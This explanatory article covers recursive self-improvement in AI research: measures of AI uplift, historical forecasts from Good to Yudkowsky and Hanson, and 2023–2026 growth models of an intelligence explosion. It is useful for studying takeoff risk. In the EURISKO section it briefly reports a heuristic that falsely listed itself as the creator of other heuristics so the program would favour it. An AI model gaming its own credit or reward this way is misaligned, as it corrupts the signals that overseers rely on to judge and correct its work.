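# AI that speeds up AI research: forecasts of recursive self-improvement and the observed record

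## What recursive self-improvement is and how a speed-up is measured

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. In its full form, the process needs no human. People speculated about the idea for decades before any machine could attempt it. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, began handing parts of their research to their own models.

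The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 defines AI research and development (R&D) automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI. It defines recursive self-improvement as the point at which people no longer have to intervene. The worry is that new abilities, in cyberattack or biology for instance, could arrive faster than anyone can measure them or build safeguards, though AISI adds that progress could also slow down. Much of the case for a speed-up rests on the number of researchers. Only some thousands of people do frontier AI research, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A company can run many copies of an AI researcher at once, which might add the equivalent of millions more.

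### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its development starts with an idea, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the learning algorithm. An engineer turns the idea into code, and the team tries it on small models because a full-size trial costs too much. Changes that work in these trials go into the main training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. The company then evaluates the model's ability and safety, and the results help researchers come up with new ideas.

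*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ones deserve computing time. Engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and gather data. AI took hold first in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and could match or beat skilled people at carrying out an experiment somebody else had specified. AI also helps with data. At the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, one employee of a frontier company said he was using AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

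It is less clear how well AI can help oversee large training runs, which takes rules of thumb and quick interventions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) found only limited data on this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They also cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. AISI reports that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, a skill researchers call taste.

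The research group Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 2, AI assists a human who leads the work, and at level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request under human supervision. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. Anthropic adopted the scale for its own research, with Claude as the grader, and by August 2026 it put about 26% of the work at level 4 and none at level 5, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

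### Assistance, automation and a loop that accelerates

A grade on that scale shows who does the work, but not how fast the work goes or whether it keeps getting faster, which are two separate questions.

AI assistance can make researchers faster by a fixed amount without causing further acceleration. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see today's tools this way, as a successor to modern programming languages and the spreadsheet. Full automation means that AI systems drive the whole research process. An accelerating loop requires each generation of AI to speed up the development of the next by more than the rising difficulty of research slows it down. Research does get harder. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a team can remove duplicated text from its training data only once, and that the field has already made several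 easy gains of this kind. If rising difficulty outweighs the speed-up from each generation, growth slows, even if research is fully automated.

The loop can also start before AI does all the research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, humans always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still feed on itself if that share shrinks fast enough and AI research labour gets cheaper fast enough. Acceleration that sustains itself, rather than a temporary rise in the growth rate, is usually called an intelligence explosion, or a software intelligence explosion if it needs no growth in computing hardware.

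Not every kind of self-improvement is recursive. A recommendation system that updates itself daily from its users' clicks gets better at recommending but not at updating itself. In *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the Chinese technology blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) makes the same point with a coding agent. An agent that fixes more bugs than it used to has improved, but its improvement starts to become recursive when it rewrites its own tools, instructions and working routine so that the next rewrite is more efficient.

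### The measures

*Uplift* is how many times faster a person or team does a specified kind of work with AI than without it, so 1x means no effect. The main difficulty is specifying the kind of work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the company's Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which is largely about what quantity might have quadrupled.

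A fourfold speed-up from AI at Anthropic could mean that the AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. It could also mean that the AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, which is much less useful than having the same staff work four times faster. A third measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This overstates the speed-up, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have left alone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years, but the company says this work would not otherwise have happened. A fourth measure is the share of work that AI does, such as its share of lines of code, but nobody has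 a good way to convert that into a speed-up.

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would if AI gave researchers no help. It is the most important of these numbers, but also the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe how fast capabilities would advance without that help. Progress may not visibly accelerate even when the multiplier is above 1, since more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility as a reason not to read too much into rising AI use.

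*Software progress* is the gain in capability from better algorithms, data and training methods at a fixed amount of computation. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the computation, software has become three times as efficient. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by this efficiency gain, so four times the computation and three times the efficiency make twelve times the effective compute. (Tadepalli instead uses the term for the research labour that a stock of chips can supply by running trained models.) Both quantities are uncertain. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and Epoch AI complains that any figure for the computation needed to match the best human researchers is a guess.

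The *time horizon* measures what a finished model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects software and research tasks, establishes how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic gives a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes. Researchers also quote horizons at 80% reliability, which are several times shorter. Horizons used to double about every seven months, but more recently have doubled about every four. The measure has two known weaknesses. METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models, so it could report only that Mythos Preview's horizon is at least 16 hours. Its tasks also leave out much of what research involves. Epoch AI gives the example of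 coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. A score means little on its own, so people track how fast the best score rises. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This method can show that progress sped up, but not whether AI's help with research was the cause.

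The measured speed-up also depends on where one places the bend in the trend line. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, reports two of the company's calculations from it. Progress became 1.86 times as fast with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast with the bend at Opus 4.6, a few months later. According to the same analysis, Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal tests, which would push these scores above Epoch AI's.

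### From faster coding to faster progress

It takes several steps to get from uplift, which describes individual workers, to the progress multiplier, which describes the whole field. The first is to apply Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which says that when one part of a process gets faster, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole can get. If a part takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. At Anthropic, for example, engineers began to produce so much code that human review became the new bottleneck.

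Suppose, using invented numbers, that coding takes up 40% of researchers' time at a laboratory and AI makes coding four times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70, with 60 hours of other work and 10 of coding, so research labour is 1/(0.6 + 0.1) = 1.43 times faster. Software progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need chips and the laboratory has no more chips than before. If the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, it becomes 1.20 times faster. Suppose also that software accounts for half of all progress and larger training runs, which AI does not speed up, account for the rest. The progress multiplier is then 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5, or about 1.10.

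An engineer who reports a fourfold gain and an analyst who finds that progress is 10% faster can both be right. In this laboratory, even instantaneous coding would raise the multiplier only to about 1.15.

Redwood Research has done a similar calculation with numbers meant as estimates. It assumes that the fourfold gain applies to all work, that software progress scales with labour to the power 0.55, and that software accounts for two thirds of progress.

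| | Invented: coding 4x faster | Invented: coding instantaneous | Redwood Research: all work 4x faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 1.43x | 1.67x | 4x |
| Software progress | 1.20x | 1.29x | about 2.15x |
| Progress multiplier | 1.10x | 1.15x | about 1.75x |

Most of the gap between the first column and the last comes from the top row. A fourfold gain on all work, run through the invented chain, already gives 1.5. It therefore matters a great deal whether Anthropic's staff meant all work when they answered the poll. Redwood Research doubted that they did. Its low-confidence guess for serial labour acceleration was about 1.55x, which its formula converts to a multiplier of roughly 1.2.

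The later steps are also disputed. Redwood Research regards exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, and across that range a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times faster. Doubling the pace of progress would take a labour acceleration of about 5.3x on its central numbers, and about 8x on its reading of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times what it had observed, which would be 40x if the observed figure is 4x. Amdahl's law may also be too strict, since it assumes that the mix of work each project needs stays the same. A researcher who can easily test ten ideas doesn't have to decide beforehand which is best, and so can use plentiful coding in place of scarce judgement and gain more than the formula allows.

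The chain also describes only a single moment. In a feedback loop, the better AI it produces raises the uplift again. Whether the multiplier then rises or levels off depends on the returns to research, which forecasters have tried to model with equations since 2023. Where forecasts of these measures differ from what observers later found, the speed-up may have hit a limit, or it may already be happening but not yet show in the measure being watched.

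## The first arguments and predictions, 1965 to 2022

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the feedback loop its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) devotes a few sentences to it in a long paper mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

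Good's argument assumes that somebody can build the first ultraintelligent machine, and he had little more than a hunch about cost to support that. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

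A bigger gap in Good's argument is the step from "better machines" to "explosion", since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, examines whether something like this thesis holds. Yudkowsky also thought Good had set the threshold for starting the loop much too high, since a machine that is good at programming but poor at most other things might be enough.

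Good's description of the machine proved more accurate than his predicted date. He expected a very large, parallel artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement, much as a child does, and handle ordinary language easily. He thought that until it was built, people and machines working closely together would do the best intellectual work.

### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030.

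The thirty years ended in March 2023. As of December 2026, the wider window has four years left, so it is too early to judge whether the forecast was right.

Vinge based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He cited a 1992 workshop where most participants thought machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute so much that machines were ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The speed of individual processors stalled at about that time, but engineers ran more of them in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

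He also expected automation to move into higher and higher levels of work first, and it has. He thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, but that prediction doesn't help anyone judge how close the event is.

### EURISKO

By the time Vinge wrote, Douglas Lenat had already tried to build a program that improved its own methods. His first discovery program, AM, explored elementary mathematics in 1976 by modifying short pieces of code, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb. It arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture about sums of primes, but then its discoveries dried up. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

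In *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on AM's successor, Lenat recounts that he first let the heuristics modify one another and repeatedly got terrible results. Random changes to code help only if a small change in the text tends to make a small, sensible change in the meaning. AM's mathematical definitions were a few lines long and had this property, while a heuristic could run to more than a page. Over six years Lenat broke the heuristics up into dozens of small labelled parts, and as the average chunk of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the changes began to produce useful new heuristics.

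EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game in which players spend a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program simulated a battle, looked for differences between winner and loser, turned them into candidate design rules, tested those against earlier battles and used those that passed to guide the next design. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 tournament. Alex_Altair, Dixon-Luinenburg and cubefox write in a history of the program on the forum LessWrong that EURISKO won again the next year under changed rules.

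This was only partly self-improvement. Every morning Lenat went through the night's results, threw out heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He guessed that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, but insisted that neither could have won alone. EURISKO could also rewrite the code that decided what it worked on next, which was the closest it came to what Good had in mind, but Lenat reports that this always caused bugs. Another failure is familiar today. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would have led the program to use it more.

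Ken Haase, who rebuilt much of both programs at MIT, gave the most precise account of why such systems stall. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) argued that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts in the next round of discovery. In his example, AM took a large step forward when one of its rules turned lists of equal length into something Lenat recognised as numbers, but the rule could do nothing further with those results, and AM never used the rule again. EURISKO did better, but it kept going only while Lenat supplied concepts and starting heuristics for each new field.

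Lenat concluded that his programs knew too little, and he turned to Cyc, a project to enter millions of common-sense facts by hand. In the 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, he argued that a program must know a great deal about its world to do a complex task well.

### One project or many firms

For several weeks in late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated recursive self-improvement on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. They agreed that AI could transform the world but disagreed about whether one small project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

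In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either "flatline, or FOOM", and was very unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. In his view, human science has moved at a fairly steady rate because the same sort of brain has been working on the problems throughout. Once a process's ability to improve itself depends on the progress it has already made, it either runs out of improvements it can find or finds them faster and faster, and a steady pace in between would take a coincidence.

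Hanson started from the historical record. He counted four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected the next to resemble them. In his scenario, companies would run software copies of scanned human brains as workers, and the gains would spread gradually through trade, with no single firm getting far ahead. In the post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson forecast that the world economy would double every week to month after the transition, compared with roughly every fifteen years at the time, though people often remember his scenario as the slow one.

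One of Yudkowsky and Hanson's test cases was Douglas Engelbart. His laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help build better tools. Yudkowsky judged this "insufficiently recursive" because the tools made people somewhat more productive but did not improve the brains that used them. Much the same distinction separates today's coding assistants from an accelerating loop. Hanson drew on Lenat's work instead. He liked Cyc, and took EURISKO's stall as a sign that a capable AI would need a vast stock of knowledge, which no small team could gather with one clever idea.

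The two also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to use abstractions that had already worked on familiar cases before anyone applied them to distant ones. Yudkowsky thought that familiar trends would break once their causes changed. For example, chips had improved at a steady pace while human engineers designed them. Engineers who thought a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd to expect them to take as long as before to design the next generation. This is a good argument that chips would improve faster, but it doesn't show how much faster, because designers also have to wait for factories and test results. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions.

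His 2013 paper is fairer to the other side than the blog posts were. It lists three conditions that would favour a single runaway project: few leading projects, secret research, and AI designs so different that one project cannot use another's improvements. He wrote that if many projects run similar systems and sell each other their innovations, laggards catch up cheaply and relative leads stay small.

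### Returns on reinvestment

The paper's main contribution was to turn "flatline or FOOM" into a question about one number, *k*. Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. For an AI, *k* would be the further improvement it gets by reinvesting one unit of improvement.

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and researchers improve the AI by 10 points. The AI uses this gain to find 5 more points, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If *k* is 1.1, the same gain brings 11 more points, then 12.1, and the gains keep growing without further help from the researchers. Yudkowsky called the outcome below 1 an intelligence fizzle. He called the outcome just above 1 "combustion", meaning growth like that of the world economy, and roughly attributed this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

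The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. The first human-made reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rounds of AI self-improvement would be slow if the AI had to wait for a new chip factory, and fast if it could rewrite its own code or rent more computers. Yudkowsky expected fast rounds and a *k* well above 1.

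Yudkowsky's main evidence was human evolution. Each step from early hominids to modern humans does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the one before, as one might expect if intelligence were getting steeply harder to improve. This is some reason to doubt that returns collapse below the human level. It is weaker evidence about machines above that level, and Yudkowsky thought the difficulty curves for evolution and for engineers almost certainly differ.

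Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave a related formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power applied to it, meaning the quantity of skilled design effort, divided by its recalcitrance, meaning how strongly it resists improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

At first people supply nearly all of O. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. Suppose O is then proportional to intelligence, measured in units such that intelligence starts at 1 and is initially growing by 1 a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, reaching about 2.7 after one year and 7.4 after two. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the growth in O, and intelligence grows linearly, reaching 2 and then 3. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion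 to intelligence, the equation gives infinite intelligence at the end of the first year. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so something the equation leaves out has to stop the growth before then.

Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low, such as existing computing power that better software could use, but no one had measured recalcitrance.

### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought that formulas of this kind misdescribed intelligence. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that intelligence depends on the body, surroundings and culture in which a brain works, and is not a quantity that one can turn up inside the brain. A human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the sea would not behave very intelligently, and most of what lets people solve hard problems lies outside their heads, in books,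 tools and other people. A cleverer machine in the same surroundings would soon run into the limits they set.

He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system of this kind, since it produces the instruments and methods that scientists use to do more science. The number of researchers and the resources they use have grown exponentially, but Chollet argued that progress has been roughly linear, because discoveries get harder, bottlenecks appear and larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination.

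Yudkowsky replied within two weeks. He argued that a brain that evolved on the savannah has managed chess and computer programming, which suggests that some minds do well across a wide range of surroundings, while chimpanzees in the same surroundings do not learn these skills. He added that scientists have had much the same brains throughout the history of science. He had made this point in 2013, when he wrote that people benefited from farming, science and computers but could not reinvest the gains in larger brains or faster neurons.

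The reply is strong against the claim that surroundings determine everything, but weaker against the argument about bottlenecks, because even a better researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish. Whether scientific progress has been linear depends on how it is measured. The number of major discoveries per decade may stay flat while computer performance doubles every couple of years, and it is not obvious which is the better guide to AI. If steady progress does need exponentially growing inputs, the important question is whether AI can supply them itself. The growth models published from 2023 onwards were attempts to quantify this.

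### What came later

Hanson has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky about the number of competitors. Several companies work at the frontier with broadly similar systems, ideas leak between them, and no project has left the rest behind. But some of the conditions Yudkowsky listed for a runaway project hold, since the leading companies are few and publish much less than they once did.

Neither Good nor Yudkowsky expected computing budgets to matter as much as they have. Good came closer, since he imagined a very large neural network and guessed that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. Yudkowsky expected an AI to make its large gains with hardware it already had or could get quickly. The gains of the 2020s came with ever larger training runs, though this does not rule out a software intelligence explosion later.

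The scanned brains that Hanson forecast don't exist yet, and the economy isn't doubling at the rates he predicted. Lenat was right that AI systems would need a great deal of knowledge, but language models learned it from text with fairly general methods, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to what Cyc's builders hoped. One of Yudkowsky's milestones came out of order. In his typical scenario, an AI far along in improving itself works out how to predict the structure of proteins and uses this to build nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that did not improve itself, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020.

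The gradual automation of AI research is the hardest feature of the record to reconcile with predictions of abrupt change. Good's loop begins with a machine that beats people at everything, whereas AI companies have handed over the work piece by piece. Yudkowsky can fairly answer that his prediction was about systems that improve themselves without outside help, and that current systems still get plenty of help. His paper also allows for systems that make slow, steady and significant progress at improving themselves, on the border between stalling and taking off. He thought that this border might be narrow and that any system within it would be moving towards take-off. Knowing *k* would make it possible to distinguish slow progress towards take-off from a stall, but in 2013 he had no way to measure it.

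## The feedback loop as an equation: models from 2023 to 2026

In January 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, published an early formal model of how AI might speed up its own development. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with training computation and with work on better algorithms. In the model, AI takes over the work of developing AI gradually, not all at once as in Good's model, and speeds up further progress through better software, better chips and more money to spend on them.

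In the model's main forecast, as summarized in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Epoch AI wrote the model's code and built a website, described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, where readers can enter their own assumptions.

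In 2025 Davidson and several co-authors asked the narrower question of whether progress would accelerate or fade if AI did all the research at a company and the number of chips stayed the same.

### Deriving r

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised in 1995 for technology in general. For AI software it reads:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, E is research effort, and c is a constant. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) count software as doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the copies improve by an equally useful amount. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working in parallel produce only twice the growth. The exponent β accounts for rising difficulty.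 If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given effort produces.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in step with A, because better software means more automated researchers or better ones. Putting A in place of E leaves:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually write this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1.

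For example, suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before it.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 39 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 182 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, 5.2 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 46 months. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software in under four years. At r = 0.7, software keeps improving forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

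Real limits would stop the first series long before month 46. Its thirtieth doubling would take about three days, whereas a large training run can take three months or more, according to GovAI. Companies could avoid this delay for a while by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Software efficiency must also have a ceiling, because any intellectual task needs some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden guess that this ceiling lies 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first software that can fully automate AI research. They base this partly on a comparison with people. A person may use about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, against perhaps 10^28 to train such an AI, and human learning probably leaves a lot of room for improvement too. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2,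 it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and growth slows from then on.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast progress is. Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions give a λ of 0.3, after allowing for the need for chips, and a β of 0.25. r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last, so a series starting with a 6-month doubling would last nearly 15 years instead of 46 months.

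Their fast scenarios therefore depend heavily on the initial jump, when AI first takes over. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Under their formula, this 900-fold increase in labour makes software progress about 15 times as fast. The extra speed contributes a factor of 5.5 and the extra copies only 2.8, because the copies partly duplicate each other's work. After looking at surveys of AI researchers and other evidence, they settle on a range of 2 to 32 for this speedup, with a median of 8. The model then gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

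### Estimating r

No AI has yet taken over all the research at a company, so forecasters use data from years when people did the work. If research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the equation holds only if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. So r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, which is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles.

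Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this calculation in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared rates of improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of researchers in each field. Software seemed to be improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4.

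Davidson and Houlden's later estimate of r relied heavily on judgement. The best data they had were for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They doubled this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it by a quarter, to 3, because computation for experiments would no longer be growing. They lowered it again, to 1.7, because researchers in recent years had found easy gains on ever larger hardware. Finally, they reduced it to 1.2 because they expected returns to worsen by 2030. Leaving out any one of these adjustments would change r by more than the 0.2 that separates the final estimate from 1.

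In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found suggestive evidence that r is above 1, but argued that the data are weak and the models behind the estimates are misspecified. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates includes theirs and an earlier one for computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Data |
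|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | none given | 1 to 4 | several areas of computing |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision, adjusted |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | mainly the cost of running models |

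Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1, so they allow either acceleration or slowdown. GovAI calculates that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

I would not read the lean towards values above 1 as strong evidence.

 

Headcount is a crude measure of research effort, and the periods compared do not always match. Tadepalli, for example, divides efficiency growth between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth measured largely since late 2022. Computing power for experiments grew alongside staff, so crediting all the progress to researchers overstates how productive they would be without new chips.

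### Researchers without more experiments

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computation. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computation to labour by σ%. Labour and computation are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

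Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as much research labour from AI but no more chips, and that the two inputs start with equal weight. If σ is 2, effective research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it rises 10-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further labour would more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, research effort is capped, and growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion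 by themselves.

They tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computation used for research, then looked at how the mix of computation and staff changed as relative prices changed.

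When the input was raw computation, the estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that labour could easily replace computation. When the input was instead the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

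The two answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computation became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it were replacing labour. But frontier models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

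Neither result is secure. If raw computation were the right measure, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should have made no difference, but it made a very large one. One of the checks on the first result, with computation priced differently, also gives a σ of 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that the first result exceeds. The second result rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate by Epoch AI, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and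 final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Forethought responds to the bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms also enlarge the frontier model by the same factor, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. GovAI notes that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that better research might improve these extrapolations. But it also notes that small tests may reveal little about what works at the largest scales.

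### Progress that depends on scale

The estimates of r also depend on how fast software has improved. A common source is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared hundreds of published models. By their figures, the computation needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

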